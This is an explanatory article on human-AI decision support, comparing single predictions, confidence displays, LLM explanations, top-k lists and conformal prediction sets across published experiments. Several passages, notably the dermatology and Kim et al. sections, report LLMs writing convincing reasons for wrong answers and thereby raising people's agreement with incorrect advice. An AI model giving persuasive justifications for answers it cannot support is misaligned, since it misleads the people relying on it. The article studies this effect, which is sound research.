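# Showing Decision-Makers More Than One AI Prediction

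## Why a single AI recommendation can mislead

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model proposes an answer and a person makes the final choice. Doctors, lenders and recruiters use such systems, and the usual argument for keeping a person in charge is that people will catch the model's mistakes. The typical display shows one answer, sometimes with a reason for it. Researchers have also built displays that show more, such as a list of likely answers or arguments for both the model's top answer and an alternative. Experiments on these displays have repeatedly tested whether a second answer helps people tell good advice from bad or only makes them follow all advice less.

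### From probabilities to a recommendation

Suppose a doctor photographs a rash and runs the picture through a classifier, a model that sorts images into a fixed set of diagnoses. The classifier computes a probability for each diagnosis: 46% for atopic dermatitis, 38% for pityriasis rosea, 9% for Lyme disease and 7% for everything else. The screen shows only the prediction, "atopic dermatitis", and not the model's confidence in it, which is 46%. If the classifier gave atopic dermatitis 95% on another photograph, the doctor would see the same prediction.

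Showing the model's confidence next to its prediction would distinguish the two photographs, provided the number is trustworthy. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Many models are not well calibrated. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI partners, cites earlier work in which neural networks were often wrong at high confidence and sometimes right at low confidence. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) showed confidence scores to 28 health professionals working on breast cancer cases. High scores raised trust but also lowered diagnostic accuracy, because participants relied on the AI too much. Low scores made them slower and less ready to agree with it.

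An explanation is whatever the system offers as a reason for its prediction: highlighted patches of the photograph, similar past cases, or a paragraph from a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating program behind chatbots. Such a paragraph gives reasons why the answer is correct, but doesn't necessarily describe how the model arrived at it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction.

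The doctor can follow the AI's prediction or reject it. Following it when it is wrong is called overreliance, and rejecting it when it is right is called underreliance. Avoiding both is called appropriate reliance, and it is hard to produce. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and counted seven in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which one made it worse, and six with no clear effect. A more ambitious goal is complementary performance, where the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. This is rarer than people assume when they argue for human oversight. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which the combination did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

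How often people follow an AI's recommendations is a poor measure of how well they decide. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) work through ten yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right on seven. A person who follows seven of the ten recommendations can be anywhere from 40% to 100% correct, depending on which seven she follows. If she cannot tell right advice from wrong and picks the seven at random, she will average 58%. Following more recommendations raises that average, up to the AI's own 70% if she follows all ten. So a display that makes people agree with the AI more often will look like an improvement whenever the AI is reasonably accurate, even if nobody has become better at spotting its errors.

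### What one explanation does to agreement

Explanations often have this effect. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from an ordinary mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without AI help, and the AI was right on ten of them. Among participants who saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 14.6 when it was wrong. Among those who saw a paragraph of explanation from an LLM, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 when it was wrong.

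The figures above come from the study's 2025 preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same figures (13.4, 14.6 and 21.1) for the published version.

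In one case from the study, the AI labelled an irregular but benign mole as melanoma, and the LLM misled people by supplying reasons to match, such as "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but irregular benign moles can have it too. A dermatologist would know this, but a lay reader saw only reasons to believe the mole was melanoma.

LLMs can give reasons for almost any answer. For their experiment, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the correct answer to a factual question was correct, then why an incorrect answer to the same question was correct. It wrote a usable paragraph each time. Among their 308 participants, adding the explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with incorrect answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Agreement with incorrect answers started higher because the researchers had picked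 questions that most people get wrong. The explanations also seem to have satisfied many readers. Participants' stated likelihood of asking a follow-up question fell from 71.4% to 28.2% when the answer was correct, and by almost as much when it was incorrect.

Studies of other tasks have found similar results, and Bansal and colleagues had already reported the pattern in 2021 experiments. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues had 320 people predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a threshold. People followed the AI more often when they saw neutral LLM explanations than when they saw the prediction alone, but their accuracy did not measurably change. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because much of the increase came on predictions that were wrong.

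Expertise helps, but it is hard to say how much. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians in the dermatology study kept their accuracy when the AI was wrong, while medical students doing the same task deferred to it more. But the task was open-ended diagnosis, and the physicians scored only 11.5% unaided, so they had few correct answers for bad advice to change. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which specialists did sometimes defer to wrong advice. In it, 46 dermatology physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from an LLM that cited its sources and judged whether the citations supported it. When a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.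 These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the judgements of support at random, so physicians who were already half persuaded may have read the citations more generously. Overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

At least one study is a clear exception. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Adding an LLM explanation to the prediction raised agreement with the AI's right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of its errors that people corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%. People who saw explanations reached 72.5% accuracy, well above the AI alone. No group worked without the AI, so we cannot tell whether this was full complementary performance. In a separate experiment by the same researchers,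 on visual pattern puzzles, explanations raised people's confidence without changing their accuracy.

The difference probably comes from how much a reader can check. An LSAT argument is all on the page, so a careful reader can test each step against the question. The same seems to hold for factual questions. Kim and colleagues found that people agreed with a wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Someone judging the price of a used car has less information to check an explanation against. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations led people to follow right advice more often, 74.6% of the time instead of 69.9%. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference within the range of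 chance. The researchers think the explanations described the system's reasoning but added no evidence about the car.

### Counting gains and losses

A second answer might fix this by giving people something to compare. It might also make them doubt predictions they should have followed. To weigh one effect against the other, let *a* stand for the AI's accuracy:

Team accuracy = *a* × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − *a*) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

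Suppose a new design lowers people's accuracy by *L* percentage points in the cases where the AI is right and raises it by *G* points where the AI is wrong. If the AI is right in a fraction *a* of cases, team accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*G* − *aL*. The design therefore improves team accuracy only if *G* is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times *L*.

If an AI is right 84% of the time, 100 cases contain on average 84 correct predictions and 16 wrong ones. Lowering decision-makers' accuracy by one percentage point on the 84 loses 0.84 of a correct decision, while raising it by one point on the 16 gains only 0.16. To improve overall accuracy, the percentage-point gain on the 16 must therefore be more than 5.25 times the loss on the 84. For an AI that is right 97% of the time, the ratio is 0.97/0.03, or about 32. Because the gain can't exceed 100 points, there is also a limit to the loss that any design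 could offset.

| AI accuracy (*a*) | *G* must exceed | Loss that a *G* of 100 points would just repay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 × *L* | 66.7 points |
| 0.75 | 3 × *L* | 33.3 points |
| 0.84 | 5.25 × *L* | 19.0 points |
| 0.97 | about 32 × *L* | 3.1 points |

A fall in overreliance can easily mislead a designer, because overall accuracy may fall too. Suppose the skin experiment's lay users saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, without the LLM's paragraph. Judging by the averages of the two groups, their loss of accuracy when the AI is wrong would shrink from 21.1 points to 14.6, a gain of 6.5. A researcher who looked only at these cases would recommend removing the paragraph. But when the AI is right, users would do 4.8 points worse without it. The AI was right on ten of the twelve photographs, so removing the paragraph would raise overall accuracy only if the gain were more than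 five times the loss, and it was about 1.4 times. Overall, accuracy rose by 7.7 points over working alone with the paragraph, and by 4.8 with only the prediction and confidence.

This problem occurs in more than one dataset. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 400 people that tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied its answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

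When there are more than two possible answers, rejecting a wrong AI recommendation does not guarantee a correct decision. A doctor who rightly rejects "atopic dermatitis" may then choose Lyme disease when the rash is pityriasis rosea. This reduces her overreliance without improving her accuracy, so *G* has to count correct final answers rather than rejections of the AI.

Overall accuracy can also hide what people are doing. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and people who follow half its advice at random, which makes them 50% accurate. One intervention cuts following to 30% and another raises it to 90%, and both bring accuracy to 60%. Only the two separate rates, for right and wrong advice, reveal the difference. (Signal detection measures go a step further and separate people's ability to spot errors from their general readiness to agree.)

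Results from this arithmetic depend on the AI's error rate, which experimenters usually choose and often set high to get enough errors to study. A design that makes people more sceptical can pass at 60% accuracy and fail badly at 97%. The formula also gives all mistakes equal weight. Missing a melanoma is worse than sending someone with a harmless mole for a biopsy, so a clinic whose AI tends to miss melanomas could reasonably accept a smaller *G* than the minimum in the table.

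### How the designs differ

Designs that go beyond one recommendation vary in how many answers they show, what evidence comes with each answer, and when the alternative appears. The doctor diagnosing the rash might see the top two answers, or a list that grows when the classifier is unsure. Each answer could come with a probability, a written argument, example photographs or nothing. The alternative can appear every time or only when confidence is low, and before or after the doctor has made up her own mind. Xu and colleagues found that both lay people and physicians did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its suggestion first.

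The classifier would pick pityriasis rosea, at 38%, as the alternative, but a doctor who knows that her patient spent last month hiking in tick country might prefer to ask about Lyme disease.

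## Lists of likely answers, of fixed or varying length

The simplest way to show more than one prediction is to list the model's most likely answers without arguing for any of them. Doctors already work with differential diagnoses, which are lists of conditions that could plausibly explain a patient's symptoms. A classifier can produce such a list with almost no extra computation, because it already computes a probability for every label. The designer has to decide how long the list should be and whether its length should vary from case to case.

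### Fixed lists

A top-*k* list shows the *k* labels with the highest probabilities. For the rash that the classifier called atopic dermatitis with 46% probability, a top-3 list would also name pityriasis rosea and Lyme disease. Such a list includes the true answer more often than a single prediction does. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) used a model that sorts Reddit comments into ten emotions. Its best guess was right 67.2% of the time, while its top three labels included the right one 94.4% of the time. Researchers call the second figure the list's coverage.

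The person still has to pick one label, and coverage caps her accuracy only if she always picks from the list. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme kinds of reader: an "expert verifier", who always recognises the true answer when it is on the list, and a random guesser, who picks any listed label with equal chance. With the top-3 lists of emotions, the verifier would be right 94.4% of the time and the guesser 31.5%. Cresswell and colleagues' real participants averaged 55.4%. They would have done better by always choosing the model's best guess, but the researchers did not tell them which of the three it was.

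A fixed-length list also takes time to read, and its length doesn't show which cases are doubtful. The doctor would see three diagnoses for the 46% photograph and three for the 95% one.

### How conformal prediction sets the length

Conformal prediction is a method for building lists whose length changes from case to case. The common version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained classifier and takes four steps:

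1. Set aside *n* cases with known answers that the model did not train on.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. A high score means that the model gave the truth little probability.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate, α, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, compute the same score for every possible label, and list each label whose score is at or below the threshold.

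Suppose a clinic has 19 photographs with confirmed diagnoses and accepts an error rate of 10%. The threshold is the 18th score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.70, the list includes every label the classifier gives a probability of at least 30%.

| Photograph | Atopic dermatitis | Pityriasis rosea | Lyme disease | Other | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: probability | 95% | 3% | 1% | 1% | |
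| Easy: score | **0.05** | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Atopic dermatitis |
| Hard: probability | 46% | 38% | 9% | 7% | |
| Hard: score | **0.54** | **0.62** | 0.91 | 0.93 | Atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea |

At an error rate of 5%, the threshold would be the 19th score, which is the highest. If that score were 0.92, the list for the hard photograph would also include Lyme disease, and the easy photograph would still get a single label.

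The method guarantees that

Pr(the list contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α

This works because, if the new photograph comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, the score of its true label is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places when all 20 scores are sorted. It lands in the lowest 18 places with probability 18/20, or 90%, and in those cases the true label passes the threshold. The model doesn't have to be accurate or have calibrated probabilities, though a poor model needs longer lists to reach the same coverage. The argument fails if the new cases differ from the old ones, for instance because the clinic has changed its camera.

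The guarantee holds on average but may not hold for a particular patient. Suppose 800 of 1,000 photographs show common rashes and 200 show rare ones. If the lists contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of the common rashes but only 70% of the rare ones, overall coverage is still 90%. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, note that applied papers sometimes describe the guarantee as "personalized", a mistake people also make with ordinary confidence intervals. No method can guarantee coverage for every individual case without assumptions about how the data arise. Designers can aim for coverage within chosen groups of patients, but this requires more data. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* reports a modified method that raised simulated readers' accuracy on the worst-served classes and lowered it only slightly on the best-served.

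### Conformal sets against top-3 lists

Cresswell and colleagues compared the two kinds of list at nearly equal coverage. They measured how often the top three labels missed the true answer, then used that rate as α for the conformal sets. Each participant did one of three tasks. Some chose from 20 labels to name household objects photographed from awkward angles, with each picture shown for 0.22 seconds. Others matched Reddit comments to the ten emotions, and a third group sorted names in Wikipedia sentences into 20 types such as "athlete" and "political party". In each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw top-3 lists and 50 saw conformal sets.

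Every participant practised on 20 examples, could choose any label on or off the list, and saw the correct answer after each choice. The lists gave no probabilities for individual labels, but they did include a statement of coverage. For one comment, the screen showed a 92% chance that the answer was among the listed emotions. Hullman and colleagues warn against interpreting the coverage guarantee this way, as a probability for a single case.

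The last three columns of the table give effect sizes, the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the typical spread among participants. Values around 0.5 count as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Task | Model's best guess right | Top 3 has the answer | Conformal set has the answer | Average set length | Top 3 over no help | Conformal over no help | Conformal over top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
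| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

People were more accurate with conformal sets than with top-3 lists in all three tasks (*p* = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008). In the emotion task, for example, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with top-3 lists. Of the nine accuracy comparisons, only the advantage of top-3 lists over no help in the object photograph task could easily be due to chance. People sorted names much faster with conformal sets than with top-3 lists or no help (effect size 0.9 in both comparisons), but no difference in speed was statistically significant in the other two tasks.

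Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single label. Much of their advantage over top-3 lists therefore seems to come from removing unnecessary alternatives in easy cases, and less from offering alternatives in hard ones. A follow-up with 50 new participants also suggests this. The researchers retuned the method on the emotions task so that the average set grew from 2.49 labels to 2.77 at the same target coverage, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People did about as well as before with sets of any given length, but the new settings produced fewer single-label sets.

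Another follow-up replaced the object classifier with a weaker one that was right 61.1% of the time. Compared with the weaker model, the stronger one raised people's accuracy a good deal with conformal sets but much less with top-3 lists, although coverage rose by similar amounts. A better model shortens conformal sets but not top-3 lists, which always have three names. The researchers had not planned these follow-ups in advance and ran no significance tests on them.

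On the object photographs, people with conformal sets were more accurate than either the model alone or people without help. On the other two tasks, the model's best guess was more accurate than any group of people, with or without lists. The sets could also pass on the model's weaknesses. The object classifier was poor at recognising some objects, such as bandages, buckets and cellphones, and people with sets tended to do worse on these than people with no help.

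Participants chose a label from the conformal set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time in the three tasks, close to the coverage the researchers had announced (94%, 92% and 98%). With top-3 lists, they chose a listed label 97%, 94% and 99% of the time. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying the length may help people better judge when to trust a list. The evidence for this is thin, because the results for the two kinds of list differ by at most two points and a longer list is more likely to include a person's own first choice anyway.

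### A thousand labels and unfamiliar images

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. Their 600 participants labelled photographs by choosing from 1,000 labels, which they could search by keyword or browse as a tree. One group had no AI help. The others saw the model's best guess with its confidence figure, its top ten guesses with their confidence figures, or a conformal set without confidence figures. Each person labelled four ordinary photographs and 12 that the researchers had degraded with heavy blur, frost or snow, so that they no longer resembled the pictures used to train the model and set the threshold.

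The researchers split the images into easy and hard by the model's performance. On easy images, the model gave the true label a probability of roughly one half or more. The best guess was right on all 20 easy degraded images, so the top-10 lists and conformal sets could add only wrong answers. Participants' accuracy was 89.6% with the best guess, 85.7% with top-10 lists and 79.5% with conformal sets.

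The model's best guess was almost always wrong on the hard degraded images. The table gives people's accuracy and, in brackets, how many of the ten images had the true label among those shown.

| Hard degraded images | No AI | Best guess | Top 10 | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter sets (30 labels on average) | 23.6% | 16.9% (0) | 36.3% (6) | 45.1% (9) |
| Longer sets (91 labels on average) | 52.2% | 40.9% (1) | 30.1% (2) | 51.1% (9) |

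The conformal guarantee does not apply to degraded images, but the sets kept high coverage by growing very long. People who saw the sets did better than people who saw the best guess or the top ten. Where the sets were longest, though, people who saw them were no more accurate than people with no AI. Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding predictions might be better in such cases.

The formula for gains and losses can be applied roughly to these figures. On degraded images, replacing the best guess with a conformal set lowered accuracy by 10.1 points where the model was right. Where the model was wrong, it raised accuracy by an average of 19.2 points over the two hard groups. The gain is 1.9 times the loss, so the replacement raises overall accuracy only if the model is right less than about 66% of the time. The same model was right on 82.5% of ordinary photographs. The estimate is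 crude, because easy and hard images differ in more than whether the model was right, but it shows that the advantage of a list shrinks quickly as the model becomes more accurate.

Length also mattered on the ordinary photographs. On hard photographs where the conformal sets averaged eight labels, accuracy was 74.2% with those sets, 64.5% with the top ten and 55.6% with the best guess, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. On hard photographs where the sets had about 52 labels, accuracy with them was 52.8%. People often missed the correct label even when it was displayed. It was in the set for 60% of wrong answers with conformal sets, and in the list for 80% of wrong answers with top-10 lists.

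Cresswell and colleagues found conformal sets better than fixed lists in every task, while Zhang and colleagues found them better on hard images and no better, or worse, on easy ones. Several differences in design could explain this. Cresswell and colleagues' sets averaged about two labels out of 10 or 20, few enough to read at a glance, while Zhang and colleagues' sets sometimes reached 90 out of 1,000. Zhang and colleagues also chose their images to balance easy with hard and short sets with long, although more than half of the sets the model normally produced had at most one label. Cresswell and colleagues saw the largest benefit when sets had one label.

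The comparison lists also differed. Zhang and colleagues put a confidence figure beside each guess in the top-10 list but gave none in the conformal sets. For an easy image, only the top-10 list showed participants that one answer had much higher confidence than the rest. Cresswell and colleagues gave no confidence figures in either list, so their result is cleaner evidence about the effect of varying the length, while Zhang and colleagues' result is closer to the choice a designer would face.

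### The number of answers, their order and their confidence

In *Communicating uncertain information from deep learning models to users* (Subramanian, 2021), 286 people typed the names of 24 pictured objects after seeing no recommendation, one or five. The five came in ranked or alphabetical order, and some participants also saw a bar showing the model's confidence in each recommendation. People gave the exact name 25% of the time without AI and between 46% and 50% of the time with it. They did slightly better with five ranked recommendations than with one, at 50% against 47%, or 61% against 57% if synonyms count as correct. The confidence bars made no measurable difference.

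Accuracy was similar with alphabetical lists (47%) and ranked lists (49%), but participants found the task harder with alphabetical lists, rating its difficulty 4.3 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for ranked lists. Their average confidence in their own answers was 67% with alphabetical lists and 73% with ranked ones. Ranking can convey information about the model's confidence even when the display has no numbers. Zhang and colleagues sorted their conformal sets from most to least likely, and of the 26 participants who said they trusted the sets, half reported concentrating on the labels at the top. A conformal set shown in ranked order is therefore partly a top-*k* list, even though its members are unranked in theory.

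A more noticeable display of confidence did help in a later experiment. Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, asked 201 people to identify 32 plants and animals by choosing among six labels. Participants answered first with the labels shuffled, then with them in the model's order. Half also saw a percentage and a coloured bar beside every label. Accuracy rose from 36% to 54% once people saw the ranking. Final accuracy was 57% with percentages and 52% without. Seeing percentages did not make people significantly more confident.

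Always choosing the model's first label would have scored 59%. The correct label was among the model's top five for 27 of the 32 images (84%), so participants could have beaten the model by picking a lower-ranked label when the first was wrong. They probably lacked the knowledge to do so, since they identified only 27% of the plants unaided.

Whether people should see a model's confidence in every option seems to depend on the model. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), 135 people classified noisy images into 16 categories, first alone and then with AI advice. One display highlighted the model's best guess. The other shaded all 16 categories in green, darker where the model was more confident. With the most accurate of three classifiers, the shading made the odds of a correct final answer 14% higher and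 the odds of people changing their first answer 30% lower. With the least accurate, it made the odds of a correct answer 23% lower and the odds of a change 56% higher.

With the good classifier, people changed their minds less often but still ended up more accurate, which suggests that they were better at choosing when to take the advice. The bad classifier misled them, possibly because its confidence figures were the worst calibrated of the three, but the experiment can't separate the effects of poor calibration from those of poor accuracy.

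### Restricting the choice to the list

In the systems described so far, people could always reject the whole list. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested what happens when people can't. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted images into 16 categories using conformal sets. Participants had to choose a label from the set in the strict version, but in the lenient version they could also click "Other" and choose any label.

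Under the strict version, a person is certain to be wrong whenever the set omits the true label, but people were more accurate under it at every competitive setting of α. With the "Other" option, they must therefore have lost more correct answers on sets that contained the true label than they gained on sets that did not. The participants were members of the public, who identified 76.0% of the images correctly on their own, compared with 84.8% for the classifier. Specialists with knowledge that the classifier lacks might have better reasons to choose an answer outside the list.

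Restricting the choice also lets the designer tune the list's length. A small α misleads people less often but makes the lists longer and the choice harder. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez try out possible thresholds on real users and drop the ones that do clearly worse. They speed this up by assuming that a person who finds the true label in a long list would also have found it in any shorter list that contained it, and that a person who misses it in a short list would also have missed it in a longer one. Each answer then gives evidence about many thresholds. Researchers can't test the assumption directly, because a person can see an image for the first time only once. But on average, participants were more accurate with shorter lists that contained the true label, except on very easy images.

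Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, applied the idea to a series of linked decisions. In their game, 1,600 people fought a wildfire on a grid by choosing one burning tile at a time to put out. An AI agent scored every burning tile, and players could choose only tiles whose score came within a set margin of the best. A margin of zero leaves the choice to the AI, and the maximum margin lets players choose any burning tile. With a margin around 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, players did about 30% better than people alone and 2.3% better than the AI. The gain over the AI is small and may be slightly overstated, because the researchers tried 45 margins and reported the best. Still, the method achieved complementary performance even though the AI was far better than its users, and players didn't have to judge when to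 trust it.

Limiting people to a list of likely answers can harm those who would have been right alone, because the system may remove their answer. Average accuracy doesn't show this harm. If the rash in the worked example really is Lyme disease, the list of two diagnoses prevents a doctor who had already thought of it from choosing it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, built a method that keeps the frequency of such cases below a limit the designer chooses. Using answers from two earlier human studies, they found that a stricter limit lowers accuracy.

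### What a person should do with a set

Hullman and colleagues raise the more basic problem that nobody has defined the best way to use a prediction set. If the doctor has calibrated probabilities and no other information, she can weigh them against how bad each mistake would be. At a 9% probability of Lyme disease, treating for it makes sense if missing it is more than about ten times as bad as treating it needlessly (91 divided by 9). She can't do this calculation with a set, because it doesn't give the relative likelihood of its members.

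Reasonable people could therefore interpret the same set differently. In an example from Hullman and colleagues, three conditions have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a set with 95% coverage contains only the second and third. A person who uses the set to check her prior beliefs might divide the 95% in proportion to them, giving 63% to the second condition, 32% to the third and the remaining 5% to the first. Someone who treats the set as a shortlist might give the second and third 50% each and disregard the first. Both misunderstand how the method generates sets, but people plausibly do either. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants described forming their own judgement and then checking it against the set, and others used the set to narrow down their options before they looked closely at the image.

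A cautious person might instead choose the action whose worst outcome, across all the labels in the set, is least bad. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that this is the best rule for someone who wants to protect herself against the worst case and knows only the set and its coverage. Under this rule, the decision depends heavily on the error rate α. The cautious doctor would treat for Lyme disease at the 5% rate, because it is on the hard photograph's list, but would ignore it at the 10% rate, because it is no longer on the list, even though the photograph and the classifier are the same. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives the best decision rule and the best sets together, again for a worst case consistent with the coverage.

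Probabilities may still not serve people better in practice, because models' probabilities are often miscalibrated and people don't use even good ones as the theory prescribes. Neither display accounts for information that the doctor has and the model lacks, such as a patient's recent hiking trip. Hullman and colleagues conclude that researchers should work out which strategies people follow, and warn against searching for the coverage level that happens to give the highest accuracy in one experiment.

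They also cite interviews in which clinicians described two uses for prediction sets: ruling out critical conditions that would make a treatment risky, and identifying patients who might have a critical condition and should stay in hospital. The labelling experiments scored participants on choosing the correct label, but a doctor can do either of these things without deciding which label on the list is correct.

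## Explaining the top two predictions

A list of likely answers names the alternatives but gives no reasons for them. An explain-top-1 display gives reasons for the model's best guess, and an explain-top-2 display adds reasons for the runner-up. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared both with a display that gave the model's confidence but no reasons.

### Highlights and written arguments

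Suppose a model sorts beer reviews into positive and negative by giving each word a weight. Words typical of positive reviews have weights above zero, and words typical of negative reviews have weights below zero. The model adds up the weights in a review to get a score, *s*, and converts it into a probability:

Pr(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

One review calls a beer "refreshing" (+1.2) and "smooth" (+0.8) but also "watery" (−1.5). The other words in the review have weights near zero. The score is 0.5, so the model predicts "positive" with a probability of 62%. An explain-top-1 display highlights "refreshing" and "smooth" in the colour of the "positive" button. An explain-top-2 display also highlights "watery", in the colour of the "negative" button.

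Large neural networks do not have one weight per word, so designers can use LIME, a program that deletes words from the review at random, records how the network's predicted probability changes, and fits a simple word-weight model to the results. The highlights then approximate how the network treats that one review.

With only two classes, a reader who sees "positive, 62%" already knows that the model gives "negative" 38%. Explaining the second prediction adds only the evidence for it, which in a word-weight model is the same as the evidence against the best guess. An explain-top-1 display leaves this evidence out, and it can matter. In one book review from the experiment, the model wrongly predicted "positive" with 62.7% confidence because of a favourable sentence, but the review ended negatively. Someone who saw only the favourable sentence highlighted could easily stop reading before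 the end.

Highlighting is less suited to exam questions, because a contradiction between two statements may not show up in any particular word. For LSAT questions, which had four options, Bansal and colleagues instead used written arguments of at most two sentences. Their explain-top-2 display gave one argument for the model's best guess and one for its runner-up, so people could also see which of the other three options the model rated most likely.

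### A proposal from medical diagnosis

The design matches an earlier proposal by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) in *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*. They were concerned with anchoring, in which a doctor fixes on an early impression and stops exploring alternatives. Existing advice for intensive-care doctors was to consider how the same findings might point to other conditions. Wang and colleagues suggested that software could help by showing, for several diagnoses at once, how much each vital sign counted for or against each diagnosis.

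They built a prototype using real intensive-care records and watched 14 clinicians think aloud as they each diagnosed one or two patients. Most clinicians did not want to see the AI's prediction at first; one wanted to form "[his] own differentials first". Once they had a diagnosis, they looked at the AI's risk estimates or at the vital signs behind them, and investigated anything unexpected. One clinician saw that the AI was accurate on the first patient, started the second case from its predictions, and reached faulty diagnoses.

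These sessions lasted about 30 minutes and had no comparison group, so we can't tell from them whether explaining several outcomes makes diagnosis more accurate. They do suggest that the order of evidence and prediction matters. Wang and colleagues recommended showing the evidence first, but Bansal and colleagues' displays showed the prediction and its explanation together from the start.

### The pilot and the main experiment

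Bansal and colleagues noticed that earlier studies in favour of explanations had mostly used AIs that were much better than people at the task. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with an AI that explained itself, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people would have done better by copying it. Bansal's team therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

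The researchers began with a pilot in which 150 online workers judged 50 beer reviews with help from a model that assigns weights to words. A third saw the model's prediction and confidence, another third also saw highlights for the predicted class (explain-top-1), and the rest saw highlights for both classes (explain-top-2). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Explain-top-1 seemed to make people slightly more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The pattern was weaker with explain-top-2, which the researchers attributed to people considering the alternative. Some participants found the highlights confusing and wanted better ones.

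The main experiment covered 1,626 people and three tasks, with a neural network in place of the simpler model.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per person | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Possible answers | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| People's accuracy alone (pilot) | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| AI's accuracy | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Average time per question | 17 seconds | 19 seconds | 57 seconds |

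Each task had separate groups of about 100 people. One group worked alone, one saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and others also saw explain-top-1 or explain-top-2. Further groups saw an adaptive display that switched between one and two explanations. The network's confidence was badly calibrated at first, so the researchers adjusted it using separate reviews. This made the confidence-only display a strong baseline, because people could already use the confidence to judge which recommendations to doubt.

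For the reviews, LIME chose the highlighted words. No automatic method produced good enough explanations for the LSAT, so the researchers turned to a preparation book. One of them shortened the book's explanations of the correct answers, then wrote arguments for the incorrect options in the same tone, intending them to sound as good as those for the correct ones. The LSAT experiment therefore tested human-written arguments attached to an AI's predictions.

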